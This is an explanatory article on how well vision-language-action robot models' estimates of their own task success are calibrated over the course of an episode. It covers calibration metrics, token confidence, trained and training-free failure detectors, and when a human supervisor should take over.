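# How reliable a robot's estimate of its own success is as a task proceeds, and when a human should take over

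## What does it mean for a robot to know its chance of success partway through a task?

A success estimate is the probability, reported by a robot or by a program watching it, that the current attempt at a task will succeed. A robot arm reaching for a cup might report 70% before it moves, 85% once its fingers close on the handle and 20% when the cup starts to slip. People who supervise robots want this estimate because it would help them decide when to take over. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) is the first study of how far such estimates can be trusted in these models, which roboticists have recently adopted for general-purpose arms.

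### From camera image to outcome

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model that many of the experiments use, produces a command with seven parts, six for the motion of the hand and one for the gripper. The model divides the range of each part into 256 bins and treats each bin as a word in its vocabulary, so it picks a movement the way a language model picks the next word of a sentence (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new image, and the model produces the next command, about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. Many newer VLAs plan further ahead. The model in *Rho* (2026), for example, generates a chunk of future actions at each control step, as continuous numbers instead of bins.

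Nothing in this loop computes whether the task will succeed. OpenVLA learned by imitating about 970,000 recorded robot runs, and its probabilities concern only the next movement. Researchers use the average of those probabilities, known as token confidence, as a stand-in for a success estimate. But Godwin (2026) points out in *CalVLA* that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp. A high average means only that the model gives one movement a much higher probability than the alternatives.

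An episode (also called a "rollout" or "trial") is one attempt at a task, from the first step to success or the time limit. It either succeeds or fails, and the result is known only at the end. Most earlier work on the reliability of machine confidence dealt with one-off decisions, such as labelling a photograph, where each answer can be checked against a correct label. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) stress that a robot instead takes a long series of interdependent steps, none of which has its own label. The outcome doesn't show whether each step went well, because a robot may approach a cup clumsily and still get it onto the table, or grasp it neatly and then let it slip.

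*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot's chance of success partway through a task as the probability that the current episode will eventually succeed under the policy now in control, given the instruction and everything observed so far. (A policy is the rule or network that chooses the robot's actions.) Because the estimate assumes that the robot continues on its own, it does not show how well a person would do by taking over from the same position.

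"Partway" also needs a measure, because episodes differ in length. The usual one is normalized progress, the current step divided by the episode's total number of steps. If one episode succeeds at step 150 and another fails at a limit of 300, step 75 is halfway through the first and a quarter of the way through the second. Normalized progress is useful only for analysing recordings, because the total isn't known while the robot is working.

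Most of the recordings come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated benchmark of 130 tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". The tasks are divided into four suites, and the simulator stops an episode as soon as all of the task's goal conditions hold. Experiments on success estimates typically run one suite of ten tasks from 50 starting arrangements each, for a total of 500 episodes.

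### Calibration

If a robot reports a 70% chance of delivering a cup, both success and failure are compatible with that estimate, so testing it takes many episodes. Estimates are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the episodes given an 80% chance succeed. If C is the estimate and Y is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), perfect calibration means P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c.

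Suppose a robot fetches a cup and succeeds 70% of the time. Midway through the task, it grasps the cup. In 75% of episodes the grasp is good, and the robot then succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 25% the grasp is bad, and it succeeds 10% of the time. The overall success rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Before the robot moves, an observer who can't predict the grasp should report 70% for every episode. Midway, an observer who sees the grasp should report 90% or 10%. Both sets of reports are perfectly calibrated. They differ for the same episode because a success estimate depends on what the observer has seen so far.

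The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual recipe. Sort the predictions into bins by their stated confidence. For each bin B, take the average confidence, conf(B), and the share of successes, acc(B). Then average the gaps between the two, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

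ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

where N is the total number of predictions. Imagine a cup-fetching robot that is too sure of itself and reports 95% after a good grasp and 60% after a bad one. It is off by 5 points in three quarters of its episodes and by 50 points in the rest, so its ECE is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.16.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and observed success rate on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Both of the overconfident robot's points would fall below it, the one at 60% far below. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to show that a 110-layer image classifier was much more confident than it was accurate, whereas a small older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They also warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents.

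The number of bins can change how well calibrated a robot appears. With one bin, ECE is just the gap between average confidence and average success, and Zollo and Zemel note that this can hide errors at particular confidence levels. If the cup robot reported 60% after good grasps and 100% after bad ones, its average report would be 70%, the same as its average success rate, so its one-bin ECE would be zero. With a separate bin for each report, its ECE would be 0.45.

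Using many bins causes the opposite problem, because each bin then holds few episodes. Zollo and Zemel divide 500 episodes into 12 equal bins of about 42 episodes each. If the true success rate in a bin of that size is 80%, the observed rate will differ from it by about five points on average through chance alone, so small differences in ECE between two methods mean little. This need for data is also the main reason the evidence relies heavily on simulation. Zollo and Zemel estimate that an equivalent study on physical hardware would require thousands of robot runs.

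### The Brier score and ranking

Calibration does not measure whether the estimate separates the episodes that will fail from those that will succeed, which a supervisor also cares about. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so it ranges from 0 to 1 and lower is better. A robot that reports a 60% chance of success and then fails receives a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36, compared with 0.01 if it had reported 10%.

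The Brier score is also best on average when the robot reports its true chance of success. If that chance is 10% after a bad grasp, reporting 10% gives an average score of 0.09, while reporting 60% gives 0.34, and lower is better. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The negative log-likelihood, which many papers report alongside the Brier score, is also a proper scoring rule. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, and its penalty grows without limit as the estimate for a failed episode approaches 100%.

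Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a standard way of splitting the Brier score in two. Take all the episodes that received the same estimate F, and let η be the share of them that succeed. Their average penalty is η(1 − F)² + (1 − η)F², which rearranges to

(F − η)² + η(1 − η)

The term (F − η)² measures calibration and is zero when the stated probability equals the observed frequency. The term η(1 − η) measures informativeness, meaning how uncertain the outcome remains once the estimate is known. Lower values are better. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the group succeeds and falls to zero when all of the group succeeds or all of it fails. Averaging the sum of the two terms over all the groups gives the Brier score.

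For the ideal forecaster of the cup task, the calibration part of the Brier score is zero throughout, so the score depends only on informativeness. At the start, all attempts form one group with a 70% success rate, and the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Midway, the attempts fall into two groups, one succeeding 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each group's score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the overall score is also 0.09. The drop from 0.21 to 0.09 is the value of having seen the grasp. The same calculation works at any step, so researchers can plot the Brier score over the episode. For an ideal forecaster that retains all earlier information, the curve never rises.

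The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, the ability to separate failed episodes from successful ones by ranking them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a lower success estimate than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Of 1,000 cup-fetching episodes, 300 fail, 225 of them after a bad grasp, and 700 succeed, 675 of them after a good one. Comparing every failed episode with every successful one gives the midway forecaster an AUROC of 0.86.

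This score depends only on the order of the estimates. The overconfident robot, which gives estimates of 95% and 60%, ranks the episodes in the same order as the ideal forecaster, so both score 0.86. Godwin therefore treats ranking failures and being calibrated as separate achievements, and claims only the first for the method in *CalVLA*.

### The constant forecast

A third forecaster ignores the robot and reports 70% throughout every episode. It is perfectly calibrated because 70% of the episodes succeed. But it is useless for spotting failures because it gives the same number whether the robot drops the cup or delivers it. The table compares the three forecasters at the midpoint of the cup task.

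| Forecaster | Report after good / bad grasp | ECE | Brier: calibration part | Brier: informativeness part | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% / 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 95% / 60% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Ideal | 90% / 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

On ECE alone the constant forecast ties with the ideal one and beats the overconfident robot, which at least notices bad grasps.

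The same thing happens with real models. Huang and colleagues compared three estimators with a constant forecast, the average success rate in a set of earlier episodes, on π0.5, a VLA that succeeded in about nine out of ten LIBERO episodes. The constant forecast had the lowest ECE of the four, 0.017, compared with 0.062 for their own estimator. But the constant forecast's AUROC was 0.500, exactly chance, while their estimator's was 0.876.

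Methods that do look at the robot can also end up forecasting close to its average success rate. Huang and colleagues tested a technique that averages token confidence over paraphrased instructions. It had a much lower ECE during execution than their own method (0.028 against 0.119) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.165 against 0.107). The underlying model succeeded about 78% of the time, and always forecasting that rate would give a Brier score of roughly 0.17. Huang and colleagues attribute the low ECE to a final rescaling step that squeezed the estimates towards the average success rate. Several of the trained estimators that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested also barely improve on the Brier score of a constant forecast.

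High success rates make a constant forecast look better than it is. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that completes 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes. Always forecasting a 96.75% chance of success would give a Brier score of about 0.03, which looks excellent only because failures are rare. On LIBERO-plus, which perturbs the standard tasks in about 10,000 variants, the same model succeeds 80.03% of the time without further training. The same forecast would then be nearly 17 points too high, with a Brier score of about 0.19.

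*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger drop: models with over 90% success on the standard tasks fell to 0% when the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings were changed. Success does not always fall that far. Huang and colleagues measured 67% for π0.5 on a set of LIBERO-PRO perturbations. A forecaster is calibrated for a particular population of episodes, so one that was calibrated in the laboratory may not stay calibrated when the kitchen changes.

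### The moment of decision

The idea of using confidence to decide who is in charge is older than VLAs. Guo and colleagues gave the example of a diagnostic network, which should pass control to a human doctor when its confidence is low. A robot's supervisor also has to choose when in the episode to act.

The cup robot's supervisor could take over whenever the estimated chance of success falls below 50%. At the start, the estimate is 70% for every episode, so the supervisor would never take over, and 300 of 1,000 attempts would fail. With a 75% threshold, the supervisor would take over all 1,000, including 700 that needed no help. Midway through the task, if the estimates are calibrated, the 50% rule triggers a takeover in the 250 episodes with a bad grasp, of which 225 would have failed and 25 are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful episodes that trigger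 a takeover, here 25 out of 700, or 3.6%. The rule still misses the 75 failures that follow a good grasp.

The supervisor's rule fails with the overconfident robot. This robot ranks its episodes as well as the ideal forecaster, but it reports 60% after a bad grasp, so the rule never applies and all 300 failures go through. A supervisor with good records could fix this by raising the threshold to 70%. Raising an alarm therefore doesn't require calibration, only good ranking and a well-chosen threshold. The records must come from the same point in the task, though, because a report of 60% before the robot moves may correspond to a very different success rate from a report of 60% with the cup in its grip. The supervisor also needs accurate probabilities, not just a good ranking, to weigh the risk of a broken cup against the disruption of stepping in.

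An average over whole episodes, or a test of the opening estimate alone, cannot show whether the estimate is right at the step where the supervisor must decide whether to take over. Zollo and Zemel ran most of their tests on the estimate made before the first movement, because they wanted a robot in an open environment to signal doubt as early as possible. When they followed token confidence through the episode, its calibration was best around the halfway point and then stalled or got worse. Waiting for a better estimate also risks intervening too late, since an observer can be certain of the outcome at the last step, but the robot may already have failed by then, for example by dropping a cup.

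## Where does the robot's success estimate come from?

A VLA outputs movements, so a success estimate has to be derived from something else the network computes. Using the probabilities behind each movement needs the least extra computation. Some researchers instead train a small network on the VLA's internal activity, or measure how far the robot has strayed from its training data. Only some of these methods produce a number that can be read as the chance of success.

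### Token confidence

For each part of a command, OpenVLA gives every bin a probability and selects the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the selected bins:

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_D) / D

Here p_d is the probability of the selected bin for part d, and D is the number of parts. If OpenVLA assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of its six arm motion choices and 1.0 to its gripper choice, token confidence is 6.4 / 7, or about 0.91. The same method works for other VLAs that output tokens. UniVLA chooses four codes from a codebook of 16 and decodes them together into a movement, so its confidence is the average probability of the four chosen codes.

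We might expect this number to track success because a model tends to assign high probabilities when the scene resembles its training demonstrations, and robots succeed more often in familiar scenes. Low probabilities can mean that the scene is ambiguous or unlike the training data.

But a robot can stay confident after a missed grasp, and it can be unsure about something that doesn't matter. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the first movement decides the outcome and the second has no effect. If the demonstrators chose the second movement at random, a robot that imitates them perfectly gives its second movement a probability of 50% but succeeds every time. Something similar could happen when an arm moves with an empty gripper, because it makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed on the way.

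Zollo and Zemel also tried other ways of combining the probabilities. The plain average had the lowest ECE across the four models they tested (0.137), and the lowest single probability had the highest (0.270). Using the highest single probability amounted to always forecasting certain success, because at least one token nearly always had a probability close to 100%. The ECE under this rule was therefore close to each model's failure rate. UniVLA's ECE was low (0.049) because it failed in only 4.4% of its episodes, while OpenVLA failed in 25% and had an ECE of 0.251.

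### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel's largest experiment measured token confidence at the first step, before the robot had moved. It covered four token-based models (OpenVLA, UniVLA, MolmoAct and NORA) on all four LIBERO suites, plus compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites, for a total of 22 combinations of model and suite.

Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046, for MolmoAct on the Object suite, to 0.381, for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten long tasks. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration tended to be better on suites where the robot succeeded more often. OpenVLA's ECE was 0.060 on a suite with an 88% success rate, 0.151 on one with a 76% rate, and 0.381 on LIBERO-10, where the rate was 53%.

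UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern. NORA succeeded in 96% of episodes on the Object suite but had an ECE of 0.210. Because no estimate can exceed 100%, overconfidence can explain at most 4 of those 21 points, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Zollo and Zemel suggest that token design may be responsible. OpenVLA's and MolmoAct's tokens represent movements directly, and their training rewards accurate probabilities for those movements. UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes, whose probabilities may have less to do with success.

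In all 22 combinations, token confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of the suite's success rate. The difference was small for OpenVLA on the Object suite (0.108 against 0.106) and large for UniVLA on the Spatial suite (0.064 against 0.027). The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because the exact success rate is known only after the episodes, but a batch of earlier episodes on the same tasks would give nearly the same rate.

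In a related check, Zollo and Zemel replaced each episode's confidence with the average for that model and suite, and the Brier score generally changed little. So before the robot moved, differences in confidence between episodes added little information.

### Two repairs

The first fix, a prompt ensemble, is meant to make the confidence estimate less sensitive to how an instruction is worded. A robot's confidence may differ between "pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug". Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rephrasings of each instruction, then averaged the token confidence across them. The robot carried out only the movement it chose under the original instruction.

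This cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) by about 40% on the Spatial suite (from 0.088 to 0.053) and the Object suite (from 0.060 to 0.036), and by about a quarter on the Goal suite. ECE fell much less for UniVLA and NORA, and rose slightly for MolmoAct. Brier scores changed far less than ECE did. OpenVLA's score on Spatial, for example, went from 0.150 to 0.145.

The rephrasings often changed the movement as well as the confidence. OpenVLA's first arm motion matched the original exactly for only 10% of rephrasings on the Goal suite and 43% on the Object suite, although the differences were usually small. Some of the confidence values that the ensemble averages are therefore for movements the robot will not make.

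The second repair uses records of past episodes. Standard Platt scaling replaces the confidence c with σ(αc + β), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α and β are the constants that best fit the recorded successes and failures. If a robot reports about 90% in episodes that succeed 75% of the time, the fitted curve lowers those reports to about 75%.

Zollo and Zemel point out that the parts of a movement may need different corrections. Nearly every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, for example, while a large rotation of the wrist is rare. When they treated each part's probability as a separate success estimate, ECE varied by up to a factor of two between parts, and no part was consistently the best or worst. Their action-wise version gives each part its own constants and then averages:

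c′ = (1/D) × Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d)

They fitted the constants on a random 20% of the episodes, tested them on the other 80%, and repeated this 1,000 times. Action-wise scaling consistently had a lower ECE than standard Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases.

Standard Platt scaling with a positive α keeps episodes in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC, but action-wise scaling can reorder them because it weights some parts of the movement more than others. Neither method can add information that the token probabilities lack. If token confidence has no relation to the outcome, the best-fitting α is close to zero, and the formula gives every episode roughly the robot's average success rate.

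### Training a detector on successes and failures

*SAFE* (2025) derives its signal from the VLA's internal features, the numbers in the network's last layer just before it turns them into a movement. The work began with a plot of these features for π0-FAST, a VLA that compresses several movements into a few tokens. Failed episodes from different tasks ended up in the same region of the plot, and in one episode the features entered that region after the robot dropped a pot. But OpenVLA's failures formed scattered clumps, and the plot for a physical Franka robot arm showed no clear separation.

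To train a detector, the researchers run the VLA on several tasks and label each episode as a success or a failure, without having to mark when an episode went wrong. A small network of one or two layers then learns to give high scores to steps from failed episodes and low scores to steps from successful ones. The network trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each control step.

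*SAFE* tests two designs:

- **SAFE-MLP** scores each step between 0 and 1 from that step's features alone, and reports the running total. The total can only rise, and after 100 steps it can be anywhere between 0 and 100.
- **SAFE-LSTM** has a memory of earlier steps and reports a single number between 0 and 1 at each step.

In LIBERO, only failed episodes run to the time limit, so a detector that just counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. *SAFE* therefore cuts every episode of a task to the length of that task's shortest episode before computing the AUROC. It also holds back some tasks from training, since a general-purpose robot will often face tasks for which nobody has collected failures. The table gives the AUROC on these unseen tasks.

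| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, real Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Least probable token | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Similarity to stored features | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Token probabilities were close to useless for ranking OpenVLA's episodes. They did better for π0-FAST in simulation, although their score of 0.69 varied widely with the choice of unseen tasks. The method in the third row trains no network and instead compares the current features with stored features from successes and failures. It does nearly as well as SAFE or slightly better, so much of SAFE's advantage comes from the features themselves. The real robot was the hardest case, with SAFE-MLP scoring 0.87 on tasks it had trained on but only 0.64 on new ones.

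Two other groups have repeated parts of this test. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also found AUROCs near 0.5 for most simple summaries of token probabilities. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA, token-based signals scored between 0.49 and 0.53, while SAFE-MLP scored 0.775.

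Park and colleagues criticise *SAFE* for giving every step the episode's final label. If a robot grasps a carrot perfectly and then misses the bowl, the good grasp is labelled a failure too. They instead train their detector to score the most suspicious step in a failed episode higher than the most suspicious step in a successful one. They also train it so that scores in a failed episode are higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The detector reached 0.834 on the same unseen tasks.

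The criticism matters more for locating a failure than for estimating the chance of one. Good grasps also occur in episodes that succeed, so a network trained on all the episodes with their final labels learns how often a good grasp leads to success, which is what a success estimate should report. However, the network needs enough episodes for the good and bad luck after the grasp to average out.

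### How token confidence can be calibrated and still miss failures

Zollo and Zemel report expected calibration errors (ECEs) as low as 0.060 for OpenVLA's token confidence, while *SAFE* finds that the same kind of signal is barely better than chance at telling successes from failures. The results differ partly because they come from different tasks. *SAFE* used LIBERO-10, where Zollo and Zemel measured an ECE of 0.381, so OpenVLA's token confidence was also poorly calibrated on those tasks.

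The rest of the explanation comes from the two parts of the Brier score, calibration and informativeness. Zollo and Zemel also report a version of ECE based on squared gaps. Squaring this ECE gives roughly the calibration part, and subtracting that from the Brier score leaves the informativeness part. The table shows both parts for OpenVLA's confidence before the first movement.

| LIBERO suite | Success rate | ECE | Calibration part | Informativeness part | Informativeness of a constant forecast |
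|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 88% | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| Spatial | 83% | 0.088 | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.142 |
| Goal | 76% | 0.151 | 0.029 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| LIBERO-10 | 53% | 0.381 | 0.152 | 0.246 | 0.249 |

The calibration part is about 30 times larger on LIBERO-10 than on Object, while the informativeness part is always within about 3% of what a constant forecast achieves. Even that small difference could be due to chance, since sorting 500 episodes into 12 bins at random would produce an apparent gain of about 2%. On all four suites, OpenVLA's opening confidence barely predicts which episodes will fail. It looks calibrated on Object because its average happens to be close to the success rate there.

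The results for prompt ensembles are consistent with this explanation. On the Spatial suite, ensembles cut the calibration part from about 0.011 to 0.005 but left the informativeness part at about 0.14. The robot's success estimates moved closer to its actual success rate, but they were no better at distinguishing failures from successes.

Timing may also contribute. Token confidence separates successes from failures best around the middle of an episode, but *SAFE* ranks episodes by the most alarming value reached so far, which may come from a time when confidence is less reliable.

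Token probabilities still contain some information about failure. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small network on OpenVLA's token probabilities, using the outcomes of past episodes as labels. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks it reached an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.48 for the plain average and 0.70 for SAFE-MLP in the same test. Averaging probably discards how the probabilities of different parts of the movement change together over time. A network can use these patterns to learn, for example, that uncertainty about the gripper matters when the hand is at the cup but not when the arm is travelling.

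However, a predictor trained on LIBERO-10 did not transfer to another robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied it to a physical WidowX arm, its AUROC fell to 0.54.

### Detecting trouble without examples of failure

SAFE needs recorded failures, which are expensive and can be dangerous to collect on a physical robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does not need them because it combines two other signs of trouble, unfamiliar internal features and plans that keep changing.

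The first signal measures how far the VLA's current features are from those it produced on its training demonstrations. After training, the researchers pass the demonstrations through the model once and record the mean μ and the covariance Σ of its features, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. During an episode, the score for the current features f is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

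(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, the distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, so a value three standard deviations away scores 9. The VLAs in this study plan several movements at once and have a separate set of features for each, so the method computes a distance for every planned movement and keeps the largest. These models also build their movements from random noise, which would otherwise make the features vary even in an unchanged scene, so Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise for every distance calculation.

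The second signal compares overlapping plans. A robot might plan ten movements, carry out five and then plan again. The five unused movements from the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one, and the two versions should roughly agree if the robot is on course. The signal is the average difference between them divided by the distance the hand covers in the new plan. A disagreement of 1 cm scores 0.1 if the hand is moving 10 cm, but 0.5 during a 2 cm insertion. A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so each new score counts for only 10% of a running average, and the alarm responds mainly to repeated changes.

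The detector raises an alarm when either signal crosses its threshold. It adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, which takes about 80 to 140 milliseconds.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real-world tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, using roughly 80 episodes per policy. Their main accuracy measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and one that raises alarms at random scores about the failure rate. The combined detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 for X-VLA, and between 0.63 and 0.96 for π0.5.

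The two signals catch different failures. Plan disagreement works well when the robot starts to move jerkily, and feature distance works better when it repeats the same failed attempt or falls back on a default motion. Combining them doesn't always help. On a kitchen task with π0.5, plan disagreement alone scored 0.99, but the combination scored 0.74 because the weaker feature signal (0.62) lowered the result.

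Both signals are indirect measures of failure. A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, and it can fail while its features look normal and its plans agree with one another. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops too early or ignores its instruction. The method also needs access to the training demonstrations, and it cannot compute plan disagreement for OpenVLA, which plans only one movement at a time.

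### Probabilities and scores

A supervisor can treat a number as a success estimate only if it is calibrated, and some of these signals are much better calibrated than others.

| Signal | Outcomes needed to build it | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, with or without a prompt ensemble | None | An average probability of movements, used as a stand-in for the chance of success |
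| Platt scaling, standard or action-wise | Successes and failures | An estimated chance of success |
| SAFE-LSTM | Successes and failures | A score between 0 and 1 |
| SAFE-MLP | Successes and failures | A running total with no fixed upper limit |
| *VLA-FAIL*'s two signals | No failures | A distance and a measure of disagreement |

SAFE-LSTM is the easiest to misread, because its output looks like a probability of failure. *SAFE* gives the rarer outcome more weight in training, so the network learns as if half of all episodes failed. For a robot that fails 15% of the time, an ideally trained SAFE-LSTM would report 0.5 for an episode whose true chance of failure is 15%. Anyone who read that as a 50% chance of failure would step in far too often.

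SAFE-MLP's running total is not a probability, so Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had to retrain the same network to predict outcomes directly before they could compare Brier scores. Their own method and the one in *VLAConf* are trained to do this from the start.

*SAFE* and *VLA-FAIL* can still raise alarms because they set their thresholds from recorded episodes. Platt scaling can convert a score into a probability, but it needs recorded failures as well as successes. Turning *VLA-FAIL*'s scores into a success estimate would therefore require recorded failures, which the method was designed to do without.

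## How does calibration change from the start of a task to its end?

Before the robot moves, OpenVLA's token confidence barely predicts which episodes will fail. Zollo and Zemel also tracked this confidence through the rest of the task, hypothesizing that a robot's estimates should improve as it sees more of the scene.

They used 500 episodes from each of three LIBERO suites (Spatial, Object and Goal) and recorded the token confidence at 100 levels of normalized progress, from 0% to 99%. At each level, they computed the ECE and the Brier score for each suite by comparing the 500 estimates with the episodes' final outcomes. The outcomes are therefore the same at every level, and only the estimates change.

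The experiment used OpenVLA and an 8-bit version of it, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The October 2026 revision of the paper repeats the experiment with UniVLA. The table gives the starting point of each curve and the Brier score of always forecasting the suite's success rate.

| Model | LIBERO suite | Failures in 500 episodes | ECE at 0% | Brier score at 0% | Brier score of a constant forecast |
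|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 86 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 60 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 121 | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | Spatial | 78 | 0.070 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | Object | 62 | 0.057 | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| OpenVLA, 8-bit | Goal | 120 | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.182 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 14 | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| UniVLA | Object | 19 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
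| UniVLA | Goal | 21 | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.040 |

Some of these curves have little room to fall, because chance variation in bins of about 42 episodes would give even a perfect forecaster an ECE of roughly 0.05 under the plain formula. OpenVLA starts at 0.060 on the Object suite, so a drop from there could easily be noise. The Goal suite, where it starts at 0.151, is a better place to look for real improvement.

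### Three ways to combine estimates over time

The robot produces a new token confidence at every step. Zollo and Zemel compared three rules a monitor can apply to these values. The current-step rule uses only the latest value, the window rule averages the last five, and the running average averages every value since the episode began.

Suppose token confidence stays at 90% for 100 steps, drops to 50% for the next five while the robot fumbles a grasp, and then returns to 90%. The three rules would report:

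| Step | Current step | Five-step window | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 101 | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| 105 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 110 | 90% | 90% | 88% |

The current-step rule responds to the drop immediately but uses no earlier readings. The window takes five steps to reflect the whole drop, so a single odd reading affects it less. The running average hardly changes, but it is the only one still affected by the fumble at step 110, which is useful if the fumble left the robot with a poor grip.

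### Improvement up to the midpoint

With the current-step rule, both ECE and the Brier score improved sharply between 0% and about 50% progress in all six OpenVLA settings. After that they either levelled off or worsened towards their starting values.

Zollo and Zemel also plotted the average confidence of successful and failed episodes separately. The gap between the two tended to be widest at around 50% progress and closed again near the end. So the estimate is most informative about the outcome in the middle of the episode, where it is also closest to the observed success rates. But a gap between averages is weaker evidence than a good ranking of episodes by confidence, because a few failures with very low confidence can create a gap even when most failures have about the same confidence as successes.

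The late decline may occur because the current-step rule does not use earlier steps, and the next movement may be easy to choose even when the task can no longer succeed. An ideal forecaster would not decline late in the task, when the outcome is nearly settled, because its Brier score never rises.

Zollo and Zemel drew reliability diagrams at 0%, 50%, 75% and 99% progress. If an estimate contains no information about the outcome, episodes in every confidence bin succeed at about the same rate, so the points form a flat row that crosses the diagonal only where confidence equals that rate. OpenVLA succeeds in 83% of Spatial episodes, so with such an estimate, a bin with 70% confidence would be 13 points above the diagonal and one with 98% confidence would be 15 points below it. As the estimate becomes informative and well calibrated, the row tilts towards the diagonal.

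On the Spatial suite, many bins in the current-step diagram are far from the diagonal at 0% completion. Most are closer by 50% and stay closer until roughly 75%. At 99%, successes and failures have similar confidence again and the diagram gets worse. Based on the diagrams, calibration is therefore good from about 50% to 75% completion, somewhat later than the error curves alone suggest.

### When ECE and the Brier score disagree

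The other two rules gave different results. The five-step window lowered the Brier score especially well around the middle of the task, but it did not always lower ECE. With the running average, the Brier score kept improving throughout the task while ECE generally got worse.

These results are compatible because averaging many values helps rank successful episodes above failed ones but also narrows the range of scores. Zollo and Zemel found that the running average was fairly successful at giving failed episodes lower confidence, but its low confidence estimates were still far too high.

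The cup robot shows how this can happen. It succeeds 90% of the time after a good grasp, which happens in three quarters of episodes, and 10% of the time after a bad one. Suppose it reports 80% for every episode at the start, when the true rate is 70%. Its ECE is 0.10 and its Brier score is 0.10² + 0.21 = 0.22. Later, its running average has drifted to 86% after good grasps and 74% after bad ones:

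- ECE = 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.19
- Brier score = 0.75 × 0.04² + 0.25 × 0.64² + 0.09 = 0.19

Expected calibration error (ECE) has nearly doubled, but the Brier score has improved because the robot now distinguishes good grasps from bad ones. A supervisor who trusted the 74% estimate would not intervene in episodes that the robot nearly always fails. An alarm threshold set from past episodes would flag them.

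The claim that confidence is most reliable in the middle of a task applies when the monitor uses only the current step's reading. When the monitor uses a running average, the Brier score is best at the end of the task, while expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be lower early on.

### What "halfway" means

Normalized progress also makes successes and failures hard to compare, because only failed LIBERO episodes run to the time limit. In the LIBERO-Spatial recordings of *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful episodes took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones took 28. The midpoint of a typical failure is therefore step 14, after a typical success has ended.

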